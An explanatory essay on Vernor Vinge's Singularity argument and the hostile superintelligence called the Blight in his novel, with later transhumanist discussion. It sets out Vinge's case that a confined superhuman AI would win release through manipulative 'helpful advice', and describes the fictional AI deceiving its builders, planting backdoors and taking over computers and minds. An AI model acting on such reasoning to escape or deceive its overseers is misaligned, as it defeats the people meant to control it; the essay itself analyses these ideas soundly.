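# Vernor Vinge's Blight and the idea of a self-spreading technological threat that cannot be understood

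## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

The Blight is a hostile superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's 1992 science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Explorers wake the Blight in an ancient archive, and it spreads by taking over computers, minds and whole civilisations, for reasons that nobody in the story understands. People still discuss it because it combines two worries about advanced artificial intelligence (AI): that a program might spread without human help, and that nobody might be able to understand what it was doing.

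Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who wrote fiction during his vacations. He earned his doctorate in mathematics in 1971 and taught at San Diego State University until 2000. His novella *True Names* (1981) was among the first stories to present what people later called cyberspace, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. Outside science fiction he is known mostly for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older ways of predicting the future fail. He told interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he had first used the word this way in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers.

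### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented his full statement of the Singularity in March 1993, eleven months after the novel, at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

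Before Vinge, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered smarter-than-human intelligence central to the Singularity. Without such intelligence, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Vinge described how much the Singularity hides from view differently at different times. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) made a more careful claim that is much easier to defend. He compared the Singularity to a singularity in mathematics, where some regularity breaks down but nothing need become infinite, and to one in physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is "less knowable"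 than what came before.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might wake up as a single mind. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification and expected them to be much easier than pure AI, because a human brain already contains the solutions to the hardest design problems. Having several routes also made him more confident, since one could stall while another progressed. When Raymond McCauley interviewed him for a science-fiction convention (McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*), he thought pure AI seemed "in eclipse" but that the supercomputers of the next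 decade might bring surprises. This was a fair guess, since large neural networks took over the field in the 2010s.

Vinge relied on the statistician I. J. Good to explain what would happen once such a mind existed. He quotes a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intellect far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

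Good had sketched this earlier, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. According to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and, at some stage, to take control. Vinge complained that Good had foreseen the explosion but stopped short of its worst consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

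Vinge based his expectation of a fast runaway on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests adaptations on living animals over generations, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years might then arrive within a century, and the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. By 2005 he was distinguishing a soft takeoff, which would take years and might have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take under 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He found reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one.

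None of this is a measurement. Vinge admitted in the essay that for the weeks after the event he had "only analogies to point to". Good's argument also leaves a quantity open, namely whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, the chain of better machines slows down instead of exploding. Vinge knew this, and in his 2005 talk he gave a half-joking law for a world without a Singularity: the effectiveness of software grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware under it. In symbols, with *E* for the software and *H* for the hardware,

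*E* ≤ *k* · log *H*.

Each doubling of *H* then adds the same fixed amount to the ceiling on *E*. Even if hardware grew exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, software could improve only linearly, so there would be no runaway improvement.

Vinge based his date for the Singularity largely on hardware, assuming that computers would keep improving at the steady rate of previous decades. AI enthusiasts had already been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It was less certain how much computing power would match a human brain. Vinge reported that at a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do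 far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

Vinge kept to his forecast. In 2009 he told McCauley that events were "on track", and in a later interview, quoted in *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on one of his other novels, he repeated the 2030 date, barring catastrophes such as nuclear war. Thirty years from the symposium ended in March 2023 with no superhuman mind, but the range he committed himself to runs until 2030.

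### Why he thought confinement would fail

Vinge did not believe that people could decline to build such a mind. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Eric Drexler, the writer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed building the mind but confining it with physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and argued separately against barriers and rules.

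Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that physical barriers would not contain a superhuman machine. In it, you are shut in your own house with limited access to data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that within a few years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and a decade takes a little over five minutes. The builders of such a machine could not simply ignore its advice, because they built it to get that advice.

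Vinge passed over the fact that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its masters also experiences every wait as a million times longer. If they take an hour to reply to a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of about 114 years. Thinking faster does not by itself give the prisoner facts about the locks or the guards, and with few facts it can be wrong for a very long time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. His argument is therefore strong when the captors keep acting on advice they cannot check, but weaker if they ask little and reveal even less.

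Vinge made an economic argument against built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous model. Safe rules might still be possible, but they would be at a disadvantage as long as rivals were free to leave them out. Vinge's argument against bans relies on the same premise about rivalry, so anyone who thinks rivals can reach and enforce an agreement can reject both arguments.

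The prisoner in the house is only a human who thinks quickly. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought most speculation about superintelligence went no further. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce a single human insight. He could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected it to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of itself, and to grow or shrink its self-awareness to suit the problem. Such a mind would have to be what later writers call an infomorph, a mind or agent that exists as information and can run on different hardware.

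Vinge thought humanity's physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Larger minds might use human-level ones as components, some of them very human-like but so single-minded that their dedication would count as madness today. He thought people still had some choice because they would set the starting conditions, and he wrote that even a large avalanche starts with something small. He had hoped that Intelligence Amplification would be safer because people would take part in it, but he ended up unsure. It might create a "sinister elite", and humans would bring a long evolutionary history of deadly competition into whatever they became.

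### The opaque wall and the Zones of Thought

Vinge said that science-fiction writers were the first to encounter the Singularity, as a problem in their own writing. Writers of "hard" science fiction tried to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and the more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they arrived at minds they could not describe. He called this an "opaque wall across the future". Writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but by 1993 even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to him to lie beyond the wall. He regretted this because he liked stories on that scale and, as he told Blaschke, neither he nor his readers were post-human.

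SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists several ways for writers to get around the difficulty of depicting the Singularity: they can show what greater intelligence does to animals, follow the people whom the change leaves untouched, or end the story before the takeoff. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge sent his characters forward in suspended time, past the period in which the rest of humanity disappeared. He wanted *A Fire Upon the Deep* to span a galaxy with starships and alien civilisations, so he changed the physics of the novel's universe.

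In the novel's galaxy, the laws of nature vary with distance from the centre, creating regions called the Zones of Thought that limit how intelligent minds and machines can be. The Unthinking Depths are at the core, where even human-level thought fails. The Slow Zone surrounds them and contains Earth. People can think there, but true machine minds are impossible and nothing can travel faster than light. The Beyond is further out. Machines there can be intelligent, ships and messages can travel faster than light, and a huge number of civilisations share one communications network. The Transcend is the outermost zone and the only one where superintelligence can exist. Vinge calls a superintelligence that lives there a Power. A civilisation in the Beyond that reaches its own Singularity becomes a Power and moves out to the Transcend, and those who stay behind cannot tell what it does there.

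The Zones keep the incomprehensible minds at the edge of the setting and leave the rest to characters a reader can follow. They also let societies with very different levels of technology meet. In "The Blabber", the first story Vinge set in this universe, traders from the Beyond visit a human colony just inside the Slow Zone and offer advanced devices in exchange for cultural goods (Brown, 2017, *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*). Vinge did not claim that the physics was plausible. He called the Zones a "gimmick" when he spoke to Blaschke, and told McCauley that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

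They are also older than the essay. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls that he had worked out most of this universe before he wrote "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88. The novel and the 1993 paper both came out of a problem he had been thinking about since the early 1980s, so the novel should not be read as an illustration of the paper. He also recalls rewriting a large part of the book around Pham Nuwen, a man whom a Power rebuilds to act as its agent, because Pham could witness directly what Powers are like. This let Vinge give readers some view of the Powers without entering their minds.

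Recent readers have found the lower Zones the more familiar part of the novels. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, likens the books' non-sentient "automation" to today's large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. A commenter objected that the machines in the books act more independently than language models do, and the reply was that people now build agents out of language models. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The same exchange describes the Powers, by contrast, as "relatively inscrutable".

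The Zones protect Vinge's characters by confining the Powers, which he thought no human jailer could do. However clever a Power is, it cannot function as one in the Beyond, because the limit is a law of nature and not a guard it could persuade. Most Powers also take little interest in the civilisations below them. The novel calls a Power that turns on those civilisations a Perversion, and the Blight is one.

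## What is the Blight in A Fire Upon the Deep, and how does it spread?

When the novel opens, the Blight has been dead for about five billion years, and nothing remains of it but instructions in an abandoned archive. The archive lies beneath the surface of a lone planet in the Low Transcend, just past the outer edge of the Beyond. In *Prolog*, Vinge (1992) describes how the Blight wakes there, partly from its own point of view. Later chapters never return to that point of view, so the prologue is the reader's best check on the characters' guesses about the Blight.

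In 1993 the electronic publisher ClariNet released the novel with 70,000 words of Vinge's working notes, which he had typed into the manuscript the way programmers comment their code. Vinge warned that the notes were tentative and often inconsistent, so they are better evidence of what he intended than of what happens in the story.

### The High Lab

A small company of "archaeologist programmers" from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the High Beyond, settles at the archive with their families and calls the place the High Lab. They plan to work carefully, writing their protocols by hand over one to five years and reading only the archive's top layer. They intend to work out when and where the archive came from and leave with a secret or two that will make Straumli Realm rich. They hesitate to connect it to the wider network because some Power might seize what they have found. They trust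 their own computers and assume that a library with no working machinery cannot do anything to them.

To read further, though, the researchers at the High Lab need better equipment, and the archive contains recipes for it. They build data structures to its specifications, then a local network faster than anything at home, then more nodes that they modify according to other recipes. Translation keys lead them from each layer of the archive to the next. After about a year, their own computers are only front ends to the machines they have built from the recipes, and the network has become a superhuman mind almost without anybody noticing. The researchers agree to a series of upgrades, each of which makes the archive easier to read, without ever deciding to build a superintelligence.

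When one of his consultants suggested changing "recipes" to "instructions", Vinge wrote "NO" next to the suggestion. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing any chemistry, and the researchers are in much the same position.

By now the Blight also controls what the humans know, feeding them lies through every camera and in every message from home. Early on, the archive suggested a safety precaution that left only an armed frigate and an empty container ship at the landing field. That precaution was also part of the trap. Only two programs inside the network understand the situation. They are copies of the researchers Sjana and Arne Olsndot, which the archaeologists started a few weeks earlier. The copies hide by spreading themselves thinly across the machines, and they wonder why the growing Blight has not found them. They conclude that the archive must have held something else as well,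 either a second evil or an antidote. The characters later call it Countermeasure.

In the published novel, people wake the Blight by accident. In Vinge's earliest draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that unleashed it on purpose, in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war, and the heroine, Ravna Bergsndot, was a secret agent working against that empire. Vinge wrote this version as far as the fall of Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works in the finished book, then decided it was too weak and started again. In a note in the prologue, he worried that the new version might disparage wealth seeking, because the researchers were now after money. The motive in the war version had at least been "morally improper". He toned the passage down, a little reluctantly.

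The publisher's blurb for Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* still follows the old plot, with a "warring" Straumli Realm using the artifact as a weapon, although even there the result is unintended. Minne's (2019) reference-work summary, *A Fire upon the Deep*, follows the published plot. The difference matters to anyone who uses the novel as a warning. A government that releases a weapon to avoid defeat knows that doing so is dangerous, and somebody could try to dissuade it, but the researchers in the published version think they have already taken precautions.

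### The escape

Some of the researchers become suspicious. For days they put their children into suspended animation, load them onto the container ship and refit the frigate, recording this work in their planning software as preparations for departure. The Blight knows and lets them continue. The humans are still of some use to it, and it is less than an hour from its "flowering", when it will be able to spread safely between the stars.

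The two ships have just lifted off, with almost half of the humans aboard, when the Blight checks the humans' oldest network. It finds an inventory record showing that somebody loaded a quantum data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight has already noticed that something is missing from its own recipes. Because of the record, it abandons its schedule and disposes of the people still in the lab. Within ten seconds it has changed more than a human civilisation would in ten thousand years.

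The frigate is three seconds from its first faster-than-light jump. On the ground, the Blight has only a communications laser, too weak to melt steel at that range. The crew refuse to acknowledge its signal and have shut down most of their sensors, because they know that communicating with it is dangerous. The Blight sweeps the laser over the hull until it hits a sensor that reports faults in the jump drive. The ship's software cannot ignore that sensor if the jump is to succeed. When the software processes the signal, the Blight gets in through a backdoor it installed while taking over the lab's equipment.

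The Blight is then a few milliseconds too late to stop the frigate. Its agents shut down the frigate's automatic controls, but the drive has already committed to the jump, and jumping without those controls makes the ship explode. Meanwhile, the container ship jumps away, and the Blight barely notices.

The container ship is carrying Countermeasure. The Blight searches itself, finds blind spots that no human installed, destroys every copy of the "poison" it can find and believes it has won. In his notes, Vinge wrote that the Blight must not learn about the escape at this point, so that it would be less prepared in the Low Beyond. He supposed that it realised off stage that it had been "gulled".

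### From Straumli Realm to the silent fleet

The Blight takes over Straumli Realm and starts sending propaganda across the Known Net, the communications network of the Beyond. Other civilisations mistake it for a "Class Two perversion", a type that appears about once a century and lasts about ten years. If they were right, the Blight's neighbours would only have to hold out until it ended. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a fan's essay with long extracts from the novel, quotes a message on the Net warning of about thirteen years of danger.

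Ravna is the only human employee at Relay, which carries a large share of the Net's traffic. Old One, the Power that rebuilt Pham Nuwen, comes to Relay for information about the Blight and works through Pham there. The Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One. As it dies, Old One tells Ravna through Pham that the attack on Relay was only a diversion and that the Blight is not a Class Two perversion. It can only guess that the Blight is "something very old, very big". Old One leaves part of itself, which the novel calls "godshatter", in Pham's mind.

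Ravna and Pham escape aboard the *Out of Band II*, a merchant ship owned by two Skroderiders, Blueshell and Greenstalk. Skroderiders are plant-like beings that ride wheeled machines called skrodes, which let them move and supply the short-term memory they lack. The four set out for the refugees' ship, which has landed at the bottom of the Beyond on the world of the Tines, dog-like creatures that are intelligent only in packs. One group of Tines has killed the Olsndot parents and holds their young son Jefri, while his sister Johanna is with a rival group.

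On the way, the crew stop for repairs at Harmonious Repose, an old and stagnant civilisation, where the Blight reaches Greenstalk. In *Chapter 28*, Blueshell is arguing over a delivery in a crowded market while the humans watch through cameras. Two local Skroderiders approach Greenstalk, and one touches fronds with her in what looks like a friendly chat. She moves away with them and does not answer when Pham calls. Blueshell insists that her skrode would never have let her forget a hard trade. The crew learn that the Blight can subvert every Skroderider, and they have to escape an ambush by Riders already under its control. Soon afterwards, a silent fleet begins to gather and follows them down towards the Tines' world.

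### How the Blight takes over

While inactive, the Blight is a set of instructions in an archive. It cannot attack anyone, and it can spread only if people carry the instructions out. Ravna explains that archives contain many things that are not sentient but could become dangerous "if only some naive young race will believe their promises". The Blight begins to spread by itself only after the researchers have built the first working network. Each captured system then helps to capture the next without further human action.

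After that, it spreads through computers. The Blight is an infomorph, so it can run on any hardware it takes over, but the hardware limits what it can do. The agents that enter the frigate are less intelligent than a human because the ship's computers are too primitive to run anything better. They succeed because the Blight had used its control of the ground equipment to plant the backdoor long before it needed the ship.

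The Blight also spreads through messages. The novel's most detailed case is the capture of Arbitration Arts, a site in the High Beyond. According to a warning on the Net, the Blight broke through the site's defences with "sapient" packets, messages intelligent enough to act on their own. The parts of the site that it converted then destroyed others that it had not. The warning says that anyone who has received High Beyond packets from Arbitration Arts in the last thousand seconds must discard them. If a computer has already processed them, the site that processed them and everything on its local network must be physically destroyed, even if this means destroying whole solar systems.

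For the longer term, the warning recommends routing all communications through the Middle Beyond and translating them down into local trade languages and back up. The novel does not explain why this would work, but a possible reason, based on the Zones, is that computers in the Middle Beyond cannot run programs as advanced as those from the High Beyond. Translation can also preserve a message's meaning while discarding any code hidden in its form. These measures would make communication slower and poorer for everybody.

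Vinge noticed a possible plot hole. If the Blight can seize a frigate with a flickering laser, readers may ask why its fleet later fails to take over Ravna's ship, the *Out of Band II*. Vinge raises the problem in a note but doesn't solve it there. The prologue gives part of an answer. The laser worked because the Blight had tampered with the frigate beforehand, and it never had that kind of access to Ravna's ship.

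Living minds are also vulnerable. The critic John Clute's *Introduction* to a 2020 edition of the novel describes whole populations reduced to "obscene puppets". Clute uses "Blight" for what the attacker makes of the galaxy, while most of the characters use it for the attacker itself. Strange Horizons, an online magazine, says the attacker damages thousands of worlds and enslaves both natural and artificial minds. It is less clear how much of the victims' minds survives. In another passage from the fan essay, a speaker suggests that the Blight's territory may contain no self-aware minds, only "billions of teleoperated devices", but admits to not knowing how complete the control is.

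The weakness in the Skroderiders is far older than the war. During its earlier life, the Blight had the species raised to intelligence and fitted with a hidden backdoor. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the Blight's design also kept the Riders stable, so that they would neither transcend nor go extinct. This makes sense as a plan, since a species that transcended would leave the Beyond and an extinct one would be useless. The Riders are also harmless traders whom other species like and let in. Blueshell and Greenstalk are loyal to their friends and know nothing about this, so Pham cannot find the danger by judging their characters. When the crew learn the truth, their suspicion of one another also does damage.

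### What Sandor Intelligence works out

The most careful analysis of the Blight in the story is a long message on the Net from Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military corporation in the High Beyond. The message, titled *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, appears about a year after the Blight wakes. In it, Sandor says which of its conclusions are speculation.

The Blight's stability alarms Sandor more than its strength, since other recorded perversions were almost as powerful. The Blight shows no sign of internal evolution, and Sandor concludes that "in some ways it is less than a Power". It may therefore never lose interest in controlling the High Beyond, which could leave a "stable necrosis" with no other sentient minds there.

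Sandor's theory reverses the usual worry about superintelligence by tracing the danger to the Blight's limitation. A Power normally moves on to other interests, but a mind that stopped developing might never do so. If Sandor is right, the Blight is a permanent danger and the Net's plan to wait it out is hopeless.

The prologue partly supports Sandor. After the Blight wins at the High Lab, the narrator says that a human might call its mood triumph, but that "simple hunger" might be more accurate. Vinge had also written a line comparing it to a fungus that "simply is" and "simply spreads", but he cut it because Countermeasure looks like mould and he did not want readers to confuse the two. But the Blight does learn. It remembers its earlier defeat, examines itself for the cause and resolves to do things differently. Its aim of regaining the dominion it once had seems not to change. A year of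 watching from outside would hardly prove that it could never change, and the story ends before anybody can find out.

Sandor has also noticed that the Blight is searching for something. Its automatic agents have tried to break into almost every node at the top of the Beyond, wrecking the network there. Its fleets have hunted for archives that are not on the Net, and it has killed at least three Powers. All of this stopped suddenly about two thousand seconds before the *Out of Band II* escaped from Harmonious Repose, and the silent fleet began to form less than six hours later. Sandor infers from the timing that the Blight learned of the ship only then, and that the ship carries or is heading for what the Blight has been looking for.

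Sandor then offers "frank speculation", asking why, if the Blight can take over the whole top of the Beyond for good, it had never done so before. Sandor guesses that it had, and that the Blight has a natural enemy. In this account, somebody long ago destroyed every known copy of the Blight's recipe. They also distributed a defence program in enormous numbers, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy of the recipe on a wide network. A copy of the defence reached the lost archive but had no effect, because the Blight was not active there. The Straumers later woke both the Blight and the defence.

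The fan essay complains that the novel never explains why the same archive held the Blight and its antidote. Sandor's scenario offers an explanation, though nobody in the story confirms that detail. The novel gives more support to the rest of his scenario. The prologue establishes that the Blight lived before and that something destroyed it, and near the end Pham says the Blight knows he can destroy it again. Sandor had proposed a test: if the fleet destroyed its destination at once, the thing hidden there must be dangerous to the Blight, and if it did not, the Blight might want something there that would make it stronger. The fleet never arrives, so the test is never completed, but Pham says the fleet is coming to destroy the Tines' world.

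None of this explains why the Blight wants dominion. A note to Chapter 28 suggests that Vinge would not have expected an answer. He wrote that truly alien minds "might as well be rocks or trees" to us, and that a Power seems intelligible only because it has created that appearance. Yet in the prologue he describes the Blight's elation, horror and frustration, with a warning that these are only rough human equivalents. He had not wanted to write from its point of view at all, and wrote "Too bad!" about this in a note to himself.

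### The Net of a Million Lies

The characters learn most of what they know about the Blight from the Known Net, which they also call the Net of a Million Lies. Vinge modelled it on Usenet, a system of text discussion groups that predates the Web. In a review for Reactor, Jo Walton recalls recognising Usenet from the novel when she first got online in 1994. Messages on the Net are mostly plain text because bandwidth is scarce over such distances, a limit Vinge set deliberately, according to a Slashdot review of the annotated edition. Many messages have passed through several translations. Readers see a name, a subject line and an argument, and they have few ways to tell whether the writer is an expert, a crank or the Blight itself.

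Sandor partly guards against tampering by collecting the same message over routes that share no intermediate nodes. To alter the message unnoticed, someone would have to tamper with every route. This does not protect against senders who are mistaken or lying. Ravna's ship can't make this check, and its copy of Sandor's message begins with a note that the sender might be an impostor.

Some writers on the Net claim that humans spread the Blight, and that it may even have created them for that purpose. The claim is superficially plausible because humans woke the Blight and Straumli Realm was its first conquest. Acting on it, the Alliance for the Defense destroys Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond, but this does nothing to slow the Blight. The Alliance was right that a species might carry a hidden weakness, but that species was the Skroderiders. Massacring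 them would not have been justified either, since they were as ignorant of their condition as everyone else. Some of the human survivors later sacrifice their ships to delay the fleets chasing the *Out of Band II*, which allows Ravna to reach the Tines' world in time.

Despite its nickname, the Net also gets much right. In a note to *Chapter 41*, Vinge wrote that the Net's messages agree on most of the facts about Countermeasure and are correct, except about Countermeasure's connection with the storms at the Zone boundaries. But Ravna and the others cannot know at the time which messages to believe.

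| Claim made in the story | Who makes it | What the novel establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The Blight is a Class Two perversion | Consensus on the Net | False, according to Old One |
| Humans are how the Blight spreads | Anti-human writers on the Net | False; the planted weakness is in the Skroderiders |
| The Blight lived before, and an enemy destroyed it | Sandor, as speculation | True |
| The silent fleet belongs to the Blight | Sandor, as fact | True |
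| The Blight learned of the *Out of Band II* only at Harmonious Repose | Sandor, from the timing | Likely, but never confirmed |
| The Blight does not evolve and may never lose interest | Sandor, from a year of observation | Unsettled |
| No self-aware minds survive in its territory | A speaker who admits to guessing | Unsettled |

### Countermeasure and its cost

Countermeasure has travelled to the Tines' world as a kind of mould in the walls of the refugees' ship. It is a device from the Transcend, designed to work at the bottom of the Beyond. It is not sentient, so the limits on minds there do not stop it, but it needs somebody to direct it. Without direction, it has been causing violent disturbances at the boundaries between the Zones.

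Pham directs Countermeasure with the godshatter in his mind. When Ravna finds him in Chapter 41, the mould has grown out from the walls and blazes with shifting light, and its branches pass into his chest without drawing blood. The Blight's fleet is about forty-five hours away. Pham first makes Countermeasure pull the Slow Zone back, as the sea draws back from a beach before a tsunami. This gives the area around the planet the physics of the High Beyond, or perhaps of the Low Transcend, which lets Countermeasure do far more. It also lets the fleet speed up to twenty light-years an hour, so that it is now only about two hours away. Near the end, the fleet is thirty light-years away and five minutes from arriving, which works out to 360 light-years an hour.

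Then the Slow Zone comes back as an enormous wave. It catches the fleet and spreads outwards for thousands of light-years, far enough to reach the Blight at the edge of the Transcend and kill it. Nothing like the Blight can function anywhere in the region afterwards, so Countermeasure doesn't have to find its hidden copies or outthink it.

But everything else in the region falls into the Slow Zone too. Faster-than-light travel stops, and so do the thinking machines that many worlds need to survive. Thousands of civilisations collapse and trillions of people die. The fan essay estimates that the destruction reached more than a million solar systems. Some of the dead had supported the massacre at Sjandra Kei, but Ravna thinks of the trillions who had lived in peace. Pham, who dies in the process, did not know how far the wave would go when he started it. He guessed a thousand light-years, or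 perhaps ten thousand.

Nobody in the novel finds out who made Countermeasure. Pham is better placed to know than anyone else alive, because he has a Power's remains in his head. He says that its designer was something beyond the Powers, and that "maybe" the device is signalling to that designer.

### The survivors who doubt the story

The sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), is set ten years later. Ravna and the children from the High Lab are stranded in the Slow Zone on the Tines' world. Part of the Blight's fleet has survived about thirty light-years away. It can no longer travel faster than light, so it should take decades or centuries to reach them, and Ravna wants to advance the Tines' medieval technology enough to confront it. When the Zone boundary shifts for a few minutes, the fleet covers about ten light-years, which casts doubt on her estimates of when it will arrive.

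Many of the children, now grown, reject Ravna's account. A faction called the Disaster Study Group believes that the fleet is a rescue party and that Countermeasure was the real evil. Its leader, Nevil Storherte, persuades most of the children that Ravna is obsessed, and he takes control of her ship's systems. Even after she exposes his plots and regains the ship, nearly half of the children leave with him to found a new settlement.

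Nevil's conduct makes their doubts look less reasonable than they are. They were asleep when the container ship escaped, so they never saw what happened to the people left behind. Ravna was never at the High Lab, and her account depends on messages from the Net and on what a man with a dead Power in his head said. The children can see that Countermeasure cut them off from everything they knew, and it did kill trillions of people. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge attributed the quarrel partly to young people's usual need to prove themselves to their elders. He added that these children came from a more advanced civilisation than Ravna's and now had to live with far more primitive technology.

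The fan essay also raises the possibility that the Blight was trying to protect the galaxy from Countermeasure, but concedes that the text weighs against this reading. In the prologue, the Blight treats the researchers as disposable and looks forward to ruling again. Pham, Ravna and the children don't know this, but readers do, so they can be confident that the Disaster Study Group is wrong about the fleet. The group's complaint about the harm Countermeasure caused is harder to dismiss, because Pham set off the wave without asking any of the people it would kill.

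## How did transhumanists come to use the word "blight"?

By 1996, some of Vinge's readers were discussing the Blight's methods as a practical problem in computer security on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The group had formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, Extropians favoured free experiment and decentralised power, and opposed authoritarian control. They also looked forward to moving human personalities into faster and more durable hardware, so they had a personal reason to care about who could break into computers.

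### The thread on perversion attacks

On 21 October 1996, Lyle Burkhead asked the list where Vinge had written about "perversion attacks", a term Extropians used for taking over another party's computers or minds from within so that they serve the attacker. Damien Sullivan (1996), in *Re: Perversion attacks*, replied as "Twirlip of Greymist", a play on the name of a correspondent on the Known Net in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He knew of no formal thesis by Vinge and pointed to the fiction, mainly that novel and *Marooned in Realtime*. The climax of *Marooned* depends on a character who has secretly taken over most of the other characters' systems and who comes from an age when such attacks were common in industrial espionage and war.

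Sullivan also suggested why civilisations in the Beyond translate messages from more advanced senders into duller languages. He supposed that the advanced languages were partly programs, like Java or the macros in Microsoft Word, so a computer that read a message would also run it. The first widespread Word macro virus had appeared the year before. The comparison fits the novel, where packets from a captured site are dangerous once a computer has processed them.

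Burkhead then asked what would happen if the warring civilisations were on the same planet instead of 100 light years apart. Anders Sandberg (1996), a Swedish transhumanist, answered that a perversion war on one planet would be fast and would probably give way to more ordinary fighting. Over 100 light years, hacking would take too long, so the attacker would have to send agents. With signals travelling at the speed of light, an attacker would wait 200 years to learn whether a single attempt had worked. Vinge's Blight avoids this delay because messages in the Beyond travel faster than light.

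Burkhead (1996), in *Perversion attacks*, disagreed about the speed. He suspected that Vinge was writing allegories about something that had long been happening on Earth, and he gave television as an example of a perversion attack. He thought conflicts between memes, ideas that spread from person to person, took centuries. Monotheism had been attacking other memes for almost 3,000 years, he wrote, and the outcome was still unclear.

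Sandberg replied that he and Vinge meant viruses, Trojan horses, code-breaking and the capture of operating systems, all of which could be very fast if the attacker used AI. He conceded that attackers could use memes too, since many famous break-ins had relied on tricking people. He and Burkhead were mostly talking about different things. In the novel, the Blight attacks both quickly and slowly. It enters a frigate's computers in seconds, but it prepares the Skroderiders' weakness billions of years before it needs them. Burkhead's television example is less convincing. Television may change what its viewers believe, but he named nobody who used it to control them as the Blight controls its victims.

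### True Names and the takeover of the internet

Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, imagined a different event, in which a program takes over the internet and uses the captured computers to increase its own intelligence (Clemmensen 1996). He assumed that the internet was vulnerable and that the first attacker would win, so there would be no war. He added that the result might not be bad. He said that the same thing happens in Vinge's *True Names*, where it results from a defence against a perversion attack.

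*True Names* is about hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in the Other Plane, a virtual world they experience as a land of magic. They keep their legal names secret because anyone who learns a warlock's true name can threaten that person in the physical world. Government agents identify one of them, Mr. Slippery, and force him to help find the Mailman, a mysterious figure who answers messages only after long delays and seems to be gaining control of computer systems around the world.

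Mr. Slippery and another warlock, Erythrina, confront the Mailman, and each side seizes more and more of the world's computers. Every machine the two humans capture increases what they can perceive and think about, until they can follow events across the whole planet. Sullivan called them "temporary godlings" because they give up most of this power after they win. Erythrina later works out that the Mailman was a security program that a government project had left running years before. It had grown unnoticed, and its slow replies had hidden how much trouble it had imitating a person in real time.

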